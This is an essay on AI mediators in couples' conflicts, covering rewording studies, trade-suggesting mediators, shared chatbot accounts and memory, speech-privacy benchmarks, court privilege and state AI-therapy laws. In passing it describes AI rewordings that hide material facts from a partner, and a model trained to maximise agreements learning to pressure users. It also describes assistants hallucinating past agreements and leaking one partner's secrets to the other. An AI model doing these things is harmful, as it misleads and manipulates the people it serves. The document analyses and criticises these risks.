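| Behavior, such as less verbal aggression | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| Self-reflection and understanding | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| The relationship after the discussion | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

Compared with no help, both versions that suggested wording did significantly better on behavior and the relationship, but only the empathetic version did significantly better on self-reflection and understanding. The warning alone made no significant difference, so people in a fight apparently need alternative wording as well as a reason to pause.

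These ratings are weak evidence of how people behaved. Participants typically rated their improvement at 5 out of 7 even when they had no help, so some may have reported progress whatever happened. Chan and colleagues don't report how many aggressive messages people sent with each version, which would have been a better test. One participant used harsh language on purpose to see what the app would suggest. The analysis also treats partners as separate individuals, although they were rating the same fights, so the sample is effectively smaller than 31.

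Chan and colleagues conclude that people need an empathetic tone to change how they think. Their data don't establish this, because the empathetic version never scored significantly higher than the neutral one. The empathetic version also added emojis and points, so its friendlier voice may not explain its results. The neutral version's instructions also specified an "empathetic tone".

Seven of the couples then used the app in real fights over four weeks, which was too small a group for statistical tests. Several people said they had no patience for the empathetic version's longer messages when they were angry, and some found the neutral version's shorter ones more practical. Couples could handle any fight outside the app if it felt too private, so the app may have missed the worst ones.

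### What a rewording can remove

The app's instructions count accusations as aggression, along with insults, labels and commands. But an accusation can be true. Suppose a father has missed two nursery pickups this month and his wife writes:

> You promised to pick Ella up on Thursday and you didn't, for the second time this month. I had to walk out of a client meeting. Then you told your mother it was my turn, which was a lie. You're useless.

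A system that removes everything accusing might suggest:

> I felt stressed on Thursday when I had to leave a meeting to pick Ella up. I need us both to be reliable. Could we make a pickup schedule?

| Original message | Rewording |
|---|---|
| He broke a promise | Missing |
| It was the second time this month | Missing |
| He lied to his mother about it | Missing |
| She had to leave a meeting | Kept |
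| She is furious | She "felt stressed" |
| He is useless | Missing |
| No request | A request for a schedule |

The change helps the couple because he is less likely to reply with an insult of his own and now has a request he can respond to. But only one of the four missing points was an insult. He should answer for the other three, and "us both" presents his failure as a shared one. If he replies "Good idea, let's make a schedule", the conversation will look like a success even though he never had to mention the lie.

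A better rewording would drop the insult and keep the complaint:

> You promised to pick Ella up on Thursday and you didn't, for the second time this month. I had to walk out of a client meeting. You also told your mother it was my turn, and it wasn't. I'm angry. Please tell her what happened, and tell me by Sunday which pickups you can definitely do.

Rosenberg's method allows such a message, since its first step is to say what happened. The accused partner can also dispute it, perhaps because he thought they had swapped days. A model that treats accusations as aggression might still hold the message back.

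A system that keeps removing one partner's complaints about the other's behavior isn't impartial, because it helps whichever partner has behaved worse. It may also pass along a controlling demand that is politely worded and block the furious reply.

Rewording can also leave the other partner misinformed. Under the 2005 standards, mediators may not knowingly misrepresent a material fact. If a wife writes "once more and I'm leaving" and the system delivers "I need more reliability", her husband doesn't know what he risks by missing another pickup. The system should leave the final wording to the sender, as SpeakSoftly does, and both partners should know that the system helps with wording. Even then, the husband can't tell how much of a gentle message is his wife's own, an uncertainty earlier researchers called "empathy fog".

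### Suggesting trades

When two people care about different things, a trade can leave both better off. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested whether AI helps people find such trades. They had 164 people each play an online seller in a dispute about a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. The buyer wanted a refund, each side had posted a bad review of the other, and either could ask for an apology.

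An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, a human novice mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. For the AI mediator, a small model decided when to step in, and GPT-5 wrote the messages. All the mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

Each side had divided 100 points among the issues. If w is the number of points someone gave an issue and ℓ is how far they got their way on it, from 0 to 1, their score is the sum over all the issues:

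w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …

Joint gains are the two sides' scores added together. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its review of the seller online. On average, the sellers gave 39 points to refusing a refund and 30 to having that review removed. Leaving out the other issues, two possible deals would score as follows:

| Deal | Buyer | Average seller | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|
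| No refund, and the review stays | 14 | 39 | 53 |
| Full refund, and the buyer removes the review | 57 | 30 | 87 |

The second deal adds 34 points, but the seller loses 9. An apology from the buyer, worth 15 points to the average seller, would more than make up for that. Without an apology, a mediator seeking only joint gains would push the seller to accept a loss.

Hale and Gratch found that when the two sides' priorities differed a lot, AI mediators tended to produce higher joint gains than human ones, though this interaction was only marginally significant (β = 0.37, p = .056). It was significant for the sellers' own scores (p = .04) but not for the buyers' (p = .16). The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. That might explain the difference, but the study didn't test it.

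The AI didn't significantly reduce how often someone walked away without a deal. That happened in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Disputes without a deal counted as zero points, so joint gains partly measure how often people settled. Walking away may well be worth nothing to a shopper, but a wife who refuses a bad separation agreement could be better off without it.

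The result for emotions was clearer. GPT-4.1 scored the emotions in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Negative emotion, the sum of the scores for anger, fear and sadness, fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It didn't change significantly with a human mediator or no mediator. When people rated a sample of the messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (r = .58) but hardly at all for sadness (.10) or fear (.03), so the result is most believable for anger.

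The human mediators were online workers who had read a page of instructions, so the study doesn't show that AI can outperform a professional, but it does show a difference in style. AFCC tells mediators to encourage the parties to come up with their own options, although mediators may also propose some. An AI that proposes a trade more than a third of the time leaves a couple less to work out themselves. They may not mind this when the subject is the car, but some things shouldn't be traded at all, such as a wife's time with her friends in return for her husband doing the school run.

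### The proposed agreement

When the partners seem to agree, the system can write up the terms. AFCC says that mediators should document an agreement, tell the parties to have an independent lawyer review it, and offer them time to think before they sign. It also lists an unconscionable or unsafe agreement as a reason to stop mediation. A couple don't need a lawyer to divide household chores, but for an agreement about the house or the children, a system could recommend legal advice and wait at least a day before inviting either partner to accept.

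A draft can also include terms that neither partner chose. If a couple agree that the children will spend "most weekends" with their mother, the AI may write "three weekends out of four" because that sounds more complete. The partner who reads less carefully may then accept a number the couple never discussed. The system should highlight every detail it added and ask about it.

The 2005 standards forbid mediators to undermine the parties' self-determination to raise settlement rates, and AFCC bans fees that depend on the result. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties reached a deal, which is reasonable in an experiment but is the kind of incentive these rules are meant to prevent. A developer could create the same incentive by training a model to maximize agreements, since the training would reward pressure whenever it worked. It would also treat a session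 as a failure if a couple talked for an hour and decided not to settle yet, even though they may have used the system well.

### Gaps in the experiments

None of these experiments had an AI interview both members of a couple and then help them settle a real dispute. The students had no actual roommates to face afterwards, and the sellers would never meet the buyer again, whereas spouses may have to go on living together. The SpeakSoftly couples discussed their own disagreements, but the researchers left out the most threatening topics.

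Participants also used the AI only briefly. A ten-minute conversation, or even a month of occasional use, can't show whether couples come to depend on a mediator or whether the mediator gradually drifts toward one partner's view. The researchers measured success mostly through participants' self-ratings or a language model's ratings of their messages. They didn't check whether agreements held or look for split alliances.

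The results also can't be extended to couples in which one partner fears the other. The role-plays did not involve partner violence, and Chan and colleagues describe no private screening for it.

A more informative trial would recruit couples with a practical dispute, such as a schedule for the children, and screen each partner alone. It would then randomly assign the couples to an AI mediator, a trained human mediator or no mediator. Six months later, researchers would ask each partner separately whether the agreement had lasted and whether they had felt free to refuse it. They could also run the narrator-swap test on the AI before the trial.

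### Three-way chat therapy

Gazit (2025), in *AI as a Group Mediator*, considers a more ambitious arrangement, in which an AI joins the partners' chat as a facilitator. Gazit hopes that it would always be available, remember how the partners deal with each other, make it easier to seek help, and support balanced participation. The risks Gazit lists are dependency, weaker self-regulation, hallucinations (facts the AI makes up), bias, and renewed trauma when the system keeps recalling painful events. Gazit tentatively presents the AI as a "relational scaffold" rather than a therapist, one that might support dialogue or interfere with the couple's own ways of resolving conflict.

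The framework is a proposal for research, so it provides no evidence that the benefits would outweigh the risks. Several of the risks come from the mediator's constant availability. A couple who can call on it at two in the morning may stop learning to leave an argument until the next day. Chan and colleagues report a little evidence to the contrary. A few of their participants said, within weeks of starting to use the app, that they had become more careful with their words outside it.

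Balanced participation is easier to measure. A system can count each partner's messages and invite the quieter one to say more. But equal message counts, like equal time in therapy, don't guarantee fair treatment, and the quieter partner may be afraid to answer.

Hallucinations could do particular damage in a couple's chat. If the AI tells a husband, "In March you agreed to stop lending your brother money," and he never agreed to that, his wife may believe the AI. Whenever the system claims that someone said something, it should show the original message. If it can't find the message, it shouldn't make the claim.

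An AI mediator with a good memory could help a couple notice that they always fight about money the week after one partner's parents visit. It could also bring up an affair from two years ago when they are arguing about the dishes. A human therapist remembers the affair too, but can usually tell that this is the wrong moment to mention it.

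## Shared accounts, memory and records

Under standard 2.3 of the AAMFT code, a couples therapist may give access to a couple's record only with written authorization from each person able to give it. A husband who wants the file as evidence in their divorce therefore needs his wife's signature too. A licensing rule in Virginia likewise lets practitioners release client records only with written consent. But when a couple share a chatbot account, anyone with the password can read, export or delete what both of them wrote without getting consent from both.

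Therapists also need permission to make certain records. AAMFT's standard 1.11 requires written consent for recording or transcription, and CAMFT requires it for recording and for letting a third party observe. AI note-taking tools complicate these rules. In AAMFT's *When the Chart Is Watching Back*, the family therapist Ezra Lockhart describes finishing an online session and finding an AI-written summary already in the record, though nobody had told the therapist or the client to expect one. Lockhart points out that the code doesn't explicitly mention tools that write the notes.

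Such tools make mistakes that matter more with two clients. They can attribute words to the wrong speaker, for example by recording her "I don't trust you" as his. Lockhart also cites a study of 450 primary care notes, in which about 1.5% of cases involved invented content, nearly half of it serious, and about 3.5% involved omissions. A therapist who was in the room can correct the draft. The transcript from a shared chatbot account records the exact words but doesn't show which partner typed them.

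### From her question to his answer

Suppose a couple share a ChatGPT account. In October the wife, who is thinking of leaving after Christmas, asks how she could live on her own salary from January. In November her husband asks whether they can afford a new car. ChatGPT advises him to wait, because he'll be living on one income from January. He learns this without searching her history, because ChatGPT has used its memory as it would for a single user.

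OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how this can happen. The wife's question stays in the chat history, where her husband can find it by the chat's title. ChatGPT may also store a detail from it as a "saved memory", or draw on the old conversation directly when it seems relevant. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail, so if she has connected her email to the account, ChatGPT's answers to him could draw on it.

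Saved memories are separate from the chat history, so deleting the October conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. To remove the information, she has to delete the memory, the conversation, and anything else that contains it, such as an archived chat or an uploaded file.

| What she does | What it achieves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the conversation | Removes it from the history | A saved memory made from it |
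| Deletes the saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that memory | The conversation |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT mention it less | The conversation and other sources |
| Turns memory off | Stops ordinary personalization | All past conversations |
| Locks the conversation | Keeps new messages in it from shaping regular chats | Anything ChatGPT remembered before she locked it |
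| Uses a temporary chat | Creates no memories | Nothing in memory, unless someone saves the chat |

She can't easily check whether she has succeeded. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may be incomplete. Her husband can also accidentally undo some of her work, because if she turns memory off and he turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from old conversations still in the history.

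ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of a personalized answer, including past chats, and lets the user open them. This feature is meant to make memory more transparent, and it helps people with their own accounts find out why they got an odd answer. On a shared account, it can expose one partner's private chats to the other. For example, a husband who wonders why an answer assumes he'll have only one income can open the sources and find the chat where his wife planned to leave him.

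A temporary chat is her best option within the account, but unless she selects "Unpersonalized" before she starts, it can use existing memories, including details her husband supplied. Its advice on leaving might then include his worries about money as if they were hers.

In August, Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing a way to lock saved conversations and hide them from the sidebar, history and search results. A PIN that only she knows would give her some privacy on a shared account, though her husband could still ask why she needs one.

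### Group chats

For a while, ChatGPT had a feature better suited to couples. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a shared conversation that people joined from their own accounts. Everyone had to accept an invitation and could see who else was there. ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory in the group and didn't form new memories from it. The wife could have discussed the car with her husband there without her October question affecting ChatGPT's answer.

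The feature still had two problems for couples. When someone added a partner to an existing conversation, the feature created a copy for the group, so the partner joined a discussion that one side had begun. Members could also remove any other member except the group's creator, so a husband who started the chat could remove his wife from a conversation about their marriage, but she couldn't remove him. A couples therapist wouldn't let one partner exclude the other from a joint session because he had booked it.

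OpenAI is withdrawing group chats from ChatGPT. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group since July 9, 2026. Existing groups are read-only in the UK and can continue elsewhere while messaging remains enabled, and members keep access to the history. A couple who want to consult ChatGPT together for the first time now have to sit at one screen or share a login, and either way the whole conversation ends up in one person's account.

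### Assistants that listen to a household

Speech gives a voice assistant a clue to who is talking that typed text lacks, because two people rarely sound the same. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that process speech directly can use this clue to keep one person's secret from another. In each test, a speaker tells the model something private, and later either the same speaker or a different one asks about it. The model should answer the original speaker but refuse anyone else.

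The tests have three levels. At the first, the speaker tells the model not to share the information with anyone, so it should refuse everybody. At the second, the speaker asks to keep it "between us". At the third, the speaker gives no instruction, and the model has to infer that, for example, a worry about medical results is private. The 7,107 examples are in English and Chinese, mostly with synthetic voices. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in English at the second and third levels, where the speaker's identity matters.

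| Model | Asked to keep it "between us" | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48 | 50 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76 | 66 |
| Kimi-Audio, after training on this task | 84 | 78 |
| Text model told who is speaking | 88 | 85 |

The first two models did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but it failed to protect the secret from the wrong person in about 23% of cases at the second level and 31% at the third. It could follow the conversations well enough to answer a second speaker's questions about non-sensitive information correctly 99% of the time.

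In the last row, a text model given perfect speaker labels still made the wrong decision 15% of the time when nobody had told it what was private. A model therefore has to work out what is private as well as recognize who is speaking. Training helped a great deal with both, but the trained model's accuracy at the second level fell from 84% to 78% when Wang and colleagues had a similar-sounding speaker ask for the secret. That could matter for same-sex couples.

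These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Wang and colleagues also repeated the tests with 18 volunteers' real voices and found much the same ranking. They reject the simpler solution of checking each speaker's voice against a stored sample, as Siri does, partly because everyone who might speak would have to register first, though a couple living alone would only need to register two people. Their stronger objection is that keeping each person's history completely separate defeats the purpose of a shared assistant, which should be able to tell the husband that his wife has already ordered the milk.

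### Reading each other's chats

The best evidence on how people behave with shared accounts comes from a South Korean study. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people who shared an AI subscription and interviewed 36. Of those surveyed, 45% shared with family, which includes parents, children and siblings as well as spouses. About a fifth didn't know exactly how many people used their account.

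Most of the rules people described (63%) were about privacy, such as not reading one another's conversations. Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted reading someone else's. Some were curious, some wanted to check on a relative, and some wanted better ways to word their own requests. The system usually left no sign that they had looked. One spouse in a married couple who shared an account thought it was fine to read the other's chats, while their partner thought privacy should apply even between spouses.

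The researchers recruited people through personal contacts and online communities, so 30 out of 36 isn't a reliable estimate for couples in general. Still, an unwritten rule against looking seems unlikely to protect anyone, because people can't check whether others are obeying it without looking themselves. Snooping also happens without AI. In a 2019 Pew survey, 34% of American adults with a partner said they had looked through that partner's phone without their knowledge.

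A chat history can reveal more than a list of films watched or calls made, because people use chatbots to work out what they think. After an argument with his girlfriend, one man in the study asked the chatbot on their shared account whether she wasn't the one at fault. She read the question and asked him why he had put it that way. In individual therapy, he could have said the same thing aloud and changed his mind before he next saw her.

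People change what they write when they expect someone else to read it. Song and colleagues found that users phrased things more politely, left out sensitive details, deleted conversations, or opened a separate free account for private questions. One person was more comfortable sharing with a brother's colleague than with the brother. Some users wrote things they hoped the people sharing the account would see. A husband might likewise ask the chatbot how to cope with a wife who never listens, and leave the question where she will find it. Neither the chatbot nor a later reader could easily tell whether he was confiding in the chatbot or complaining to his wife.

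A log of who opened which conversation might reduce casual snooping. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which people spied less when the other person could tell. But the log would require a way to identify who is using the account, and it wouldn't deter a partner who openly demands to read everything. In a relationship with coercive control, deleting a conversation may also cause more trouble than keeping it would have.

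### Who keeps the account after a break-up

When a couple leave therapy, the therapist keeps the record, and the rule about signatures still applies. A shared chatbot account usually belongs to the partner whose email address and card are on it. If a husband changes the password on the day his wife moves out, she loses access to her own conversations and he keeps them. One account owner in the Korean study thought that paying for the subscription gave the payer full control, including the authority to delete anything. Payment is a poor reason to give the husband two years of his wife's private questions, though it may be a reasonable basis for deciding who manages the billing.

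If nobody changes the password, the wife's old tablet may also stay logged in, and she can go on reading what her husband asks about dating or the custody case. Song and colleagues cite the case of a woman whose former husband had logged into her Google account to track her location. Separating couples tend to think of the bank account first and may not remember the AI subscription for months.

Ideally, each partner would save a copy of what they wrote and delete it from the account before the account changes hands. A shared login makes this difficult because an export contains both partners' conversations, and deleting everything erases both. The company can't divide the history fairly if it never recorded who was typing. The partner who leaves should also disconnect any email or files and delete saved memories, or the system may keep using facts about them, such as a food allergy, when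 it answers their ex's new partner.

Deleting chats can be a mistake when a divorce is likely, because American courts can penalize people who destroy relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. A wife whose chats mention hidden savings should ask a lawyer before she clears the history, even if her main reason is to keep her husband from reading it.

### Therapy privilege and AI chats in court

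Confidentiality limits what a therapist may tell others. Privilege is a legal right to keep certain communications out of court. The US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). But divorce cases normally go to state courts, where state law determines who holds the privilege and what its exceptions are.

In California, the client holds the psychotherapist-patient privilege. When two people hold it jointly, one person's waiver doesn't take away the other's right to claim it. If a husband wants the couple's therapist to testify that his wife admitted hiding money, he can waive his own privilege, but she can still object. The privilege has exceptions. For example, a spouse who makes their own mental condition an issue in the case can lose it for communications about that condition.

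California's psychotherapist-patient privilege covers licensed psychologists, family therapists and certain other professionals, but not chatbots. The state also protects confidential communications between spouses, except in a case that one spouse brings against the other. So a couple who discuss their marriage in a shared AI conversation can't rely on either rule to keep that conversation out of their divorce case.

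Two federal rulings from February 2026 considered whether other privileges protect AI chats. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York ruled that a man charged with fraud couldn't withhold documents he had made with Claude while working on his defense, because Claude isn't a lawyer, the terms of service gave him no good reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a plaintiff representing herself didn't have to hand over her ChatGPT material, because it was part of her preparation for the lawsuit.

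Neither case was a divorce, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the distinction between the cases is useful for couples. A wife who represents herself and uses a chatbot to draft her divorce papers could argue, as the Michigan plaintiff did, that she was preparing her case. If she spent the previous spring asking the same chatbot whether she still loved her husband, that argument doesn't cover those chats, however private they felt. His lawyer could ask for them if they bear on something the court has to decide, such as custody.

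A court can also order a company to keep chats that users thought were gone. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in copyright suits by news publishers and authors, even though the users had no part in the suits. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

Shared accounts can also make it unclear who wrote a message. If someone uses a couple's account to ask how to hide money from a spouse, each spouse can say the other typed it. The time, the device and the surrounding messages may or may not show who did. A therapist's notes are less complete than a transcript, but they record which client was speaking.

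### Three designs

A developer could try to prevent these problems by giving each partner an account plus a shared space, by keeping one account and having the AI recognize who is speaking, or by having the AI remember nothing. These designs would handle the wife's question about living on her own salary very differently.

| Design | Her question about living alone | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts with a shared space | Stays in her account unless she posts it in the shared space | Two accounts to manage, and joint advice that ignores what each said privately |
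| One account with speaker recognition | Stays from her husband if the system recognizes him and realizes the question is private | Mistakes, stored voice data, and no protection for typed messages |
| No memory | Can't affect his answers later | Both have to explain their situation every time, and the system can't notice patterns |

Separate accounts come closest to the therapist's rule, since each partner controls their own record. That control weakens if the system reads both private histories when it writes in the shared space. Chen and colleagues report that models leaked more in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one conversations, and that a single leak in a group reaches several people. ChatGPT's group chats excluded personal memory altogether, which was safer than relying on the model not to reveal it.

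The shared space needs its own rules on deletion. One partner shouldn't be able to erase the only copy of an agreement about the children, and both should keep a copy if they separate. Developers also have to make deletion work reliably. Chen and colleagues found studies of shared memory in which deletions and restrictions didn't apply consistently to every user. Separate accounts don't protect someone whose partner demands the password, and they may cost more. Several people in the Korean study shared an account because they found a subscription of about $20 a month expensive. A free second account for private questions would solve much of the cost problem for them.

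Speaker recognition takes the least effort, which makes it attractive for a device in the kitchen. It is the weakest protection for a serious secret, because one mistake is enough to disclose it. Chen and colleagues also warn that attaching a name to everything people say means keeping more information about them. When a couple's shared history has no names, either partner can deny having said something. Adding names would make it easier to tell who said what, but would also make the history more damaging if a court demanded it. Speaker recognition suits information that is merely annoying to mix up, such as alarms and playlists.

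A system without memory can't use the wife's question when it answers her husband. But he can still read her question in the chat history unless the product also deletes the conversation, because turning off personalization leaves old chats in place. She also loses some useful help, since the system can't remind her in January that she made a budget in October, or point out that she has asked the same question after every visit from his parents.

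For most couples, separate accounts are the best default, with a shared space that contains only what the partners put there. A device that anyone in the house can talk to should store little beyond things like the shopping list. Someone who shares a login and has a question they wouldn't want their partner to read should ask it from another account, on a device the partner doesn't use.

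## Consent, accountability and regulation

Rules on clients, secrets and neutrality bind couples therapists because clients agree to the terms before treatment starts, and because a therapist who breaks them can lose a professional membership or license, or be held liable in a lawsuit. A company that offers couples an AI system can copy the consent form, but it doesn't hold a license that can be revoked.

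### Joining because a partner insists

Under standard 1.2 of the AAMFT code, therapists obtain informed consent in language that clients can reasonably understand. Consent generally has five elements. Suppose a wife tells her husband that she'll stay with her sister unless he joins her in a session with an AI mediator, and he does.

| Element of consent | The husband's situation |
|---|---|
| He is capable of consenting | He is an adult, but the AI can't tell that he has drunk most of a bottle of wine |
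| He knows how the process works | He needs to know who can read the transcript, and that his wife has already talked to the AI for three months |
| He knows the risks and benefits of any method that lacks recognized standards | The company should tell him that nobody has properly tested AI mediation on couples' real disputes |
| He agrees freely, without undue influence | It depends on what would happen if he refused |
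| Someone documents his consent | A click shows only that somebody using his account agreed |

The wife's ultimatum is pressure, but probably not undue influence. She is entitled to stay with her sister, and he is better off knowing that she plans to. Many people start couples therapy after a conversation like this. It would be different if she threatened to tell his employer about his drinking, or if he were afraid of her.

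As a rough test, an ultimatum isn't coercive if the partner giving it is only announcing a choice that was theirs to make anyway. The test works badly when one partner depends on the other. A husband who earns all the money may be free to stop paying for his wife's phone, but if he threatens to do so unless she takes part, her agreement is weak evidence that she consents. A therapist would see the reluctant partner alone and ask what would happen if they said no.

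An AI system could also ask each partner privately for consent and start only if both agree, without telling either what the other answered. But if the session didn't start, a partner who had agreed would know that the other had declined, unless the system also turned away some couples who had both agreed.

### Changing and withdrawing consent

A therapist asks a couple for consent again when the work changes, because a couple who agreed to talk about chores may not want to negotiate a separation. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* has a similar rule for therapists who use AI to record sessions. They need written consent once, then again only if the purpose or manner of use materially changes.

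A couple's AI system would clearly need new consent before it started reading one partner's email. It is harder to decide whether a new model requires new consent. The new model may flatter its users more than the old one did, and a couple would certainly want to know that. But if the system asks for consent at every update, people will click yes without reading. It seems enough to announce updates and ask for new consent only when the system will use new information or serve a new purpose.

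CAMFT's standard 3.1 protects a client's right to leave therapy. If a husband stops coming, the joint therapy ends, even if his wife wants to continue. With chat software, she can ordinarily keep typing in the same conversation and get advice based on everything he wrote. When one partner withdraws, the system should close the joint conversation to new messages and start any later work with the other partner separately.

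Therapists are less free to end therapy than their clients are, because under AAMFT's standard 1.10 they may not abandon clients without making reasonable arrangements for treatment to continue. A company that retires a product, as OpenAI did with group chats, has no such duty unless it has promised to do the same. If it followed standard 1.10, it would give couples notice, let both partners save their work, and help those in the middle of something serious find a human mediator or therapist.

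### Who answers for a breach

When a therapist tells a wife about her husband's affair without his written permission, the husband can complain to AAMFT's ethics committee if the therapist is a member. If the therapist tries to resign during the investigation, any notice AAMFT publishes about its decision will mention the attempt. But membership is voluntary, so an expelled therapist can keep practicing. To stop the therapist from practicing, the husband has to persuade the state licensing board to suspend or revoke the license. To get compensation, he has to sue and show that the disclosure harmed him.

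If an AI system reveals a man's secret to his wife, no committee or licensing board has authority over the system. Some states can fine the company, up to $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada, but the state keeps the money. Both fines are for offering or claiming to offer therapy, so a company could leak his secret without incurring either.

He may do better with consumer protection law, which bans deceiving customers. If the company promised to keep his messages private, the leak makes that promise false. States can also sue under these laws. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. According to Quartz (2026), regulators in states without an AI law can still use their existing powers against AI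 companies. Consumer protection laws are less useful against an AI that quietly sides with the wife for six months, unless the company promised that the AI wouldn't take sides.

When a therapist recommends the AI, the therapist and the developer are responsible for different things. Colorado's act does not make therapists liable for defects attributable to the developer, and it leaves the developer's liability to consumer protection law. A therapist could still face a complaint for recommending a product without looking into it.

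### Therapists who use AI

AAMFT's standard 6.2 bars technology from replacing the therapist's treatment decisions. A therapist may read an AI summary suggesting that a couple try living apart, but must decide independently whether to raise the idea.

Under CAMFT 6.5, therapists who use AI tell clients its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. They get consent for AI used in therapy or in related services at their direction, and document why they use it (6.6). They don't exert undue influence on the client's choice, and if a client objects, they offer a reasonable alternative or, if there isn't one, a referral (6.7). The Alaska Board of Marital and Family Therapy's position statement *Use of AI in Marital and Family Therapy* also supports a right to opt out without losing access to therapy.

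These rules refer to "clients/patients" but don't cover cases where one partner agrees and the other objects. The sensible reading is that one objection is enough to keep AI out of joint sessions, since the couple can do therapy without AI and the partner who objects can't take back a recording once it is made.

Under 6.8, therapists remain accountable for every clinical decision and thoroughly review AI-generated results before using them. They also evaluate tools that give clients feedback before recommending them, and keep checking whether the tools work. So a therapist who assigns a couple an app for practicing arguments at home is responsible for checking it. The duty doesn't seem to cover what the couple ask ChatGPT on their own initiative.

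### Nine systemic principles

Consent rules mostly protect one person at a time. In a 2026 paper, Hertlein, Springer and Rajaei proposed nine principles for AI in couple and family therapy that also consider the people around that person. Hertlein lists the principles in her article on AI as a third actor. The questions in the table illustrate how each one might apply to a couple.

| Principle | Question for a couple using AI |
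|---|---|
| Individual and collective autonomy | Did each partner choose this, and did they choose it together? |
| Safety | Could a joint conversation get one of them hurt? |
| Confidentiality with multiple stakeholders | Whose permission does the system need to share a message about both of them? |
| Transparency and informed consent | Do both know what the AI has already read? |
| Professional responsibility | Which person answers for its advice? |
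| Systemic beneficence | Does advice that helps her harm him or their children? |
| Fidelity to the therapeutic relationship | Is the AI undermining their work with a therapist? |
| Effectiveness | Does it help, or do they only like using it? |
| Systemic justice and fairness | Does it work as well for the partner who writes badly? |

Collective autonomy is the least familiar of these ideas. Hertlein's article doesn't define it, but it presumably means that some decisions belong to the couple as well as to each partner. If both partners separately start asking chatbots about the marriage, each has made a free choice, and there is little to object to under ordinary individual ethics. But every argument they have may now involve two chatbots, which they never decided on together.

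When a couple says "we decided," it often means that the more forceful partner decided. In a group of ten, a majority can outvote the loudest member, but a couple that disagrees has no majority. Collective autonomy should therefore add a requirement that both partners agree, and should never be used to override one partner's refusal.

### Laws on AI therapy

American states began passing laws on AI therapy in 2025. The table draws on the statutes of Utah, Nevada, Illinois and Colorado, and on the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. For Rhode Island and Tennessee, it uses *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website.

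| State | In force since | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 7, 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users write |
| Nevada | July 1, 2025 | No AI that claims to provide mental health care or is specifically programmed to provide it |
| Illinois | August 1, 2025 | No therapy by AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| California | January 1, 2026 | No AI that falsely implies it has a health care license |
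| Rhode Island | June 22, 2026 | Much the same as Illinois |
| Tennessee | July 1, 2026 | No advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Colorado | August 12, 2026 | No claims that AI provides psychotherapy, and limits on how therapists use it |

In June 2026, Vermont passed a law similar to Illinois's. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) reports that Maine now also allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. Idaho, like Tennessee, bars chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

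*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts Tennessee and Colorado among the bans, which slightly overstates what their laws do. Tennessee's law is about advertising. Colorado's restricts what companies may claim and what therapists may do, but has no general ban on companies offering AI therapy chatbots.

The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, which would have allowed only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy, including through AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT) as one of the bill's three sponsors. Therapists have good reasons to worry about AI therapy, but they also have an interest in keeping out a cheap competitor.

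The European Union has no comparable law on AI therapy, but its general laws on AI and data protection are relevant. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting certain vulnerabilities. Data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and sex lives, and if a company relies on people's consent, they must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The law also protects people who never used the product, such as an absent partner. The Illinois approach would be hard to copy in Britain, because anyone there may call themselves a psychotherapist or counselor without a license.

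### Two users in conflict

None of the laws in Illinois, Nevada, Utah or Colorado addresses two users whose interests conflict, and they may not all cover AI for couples. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve "an individual's mental health or behavioral health". A company could argue that an app that helps couples with fights about money falls outside this definition.

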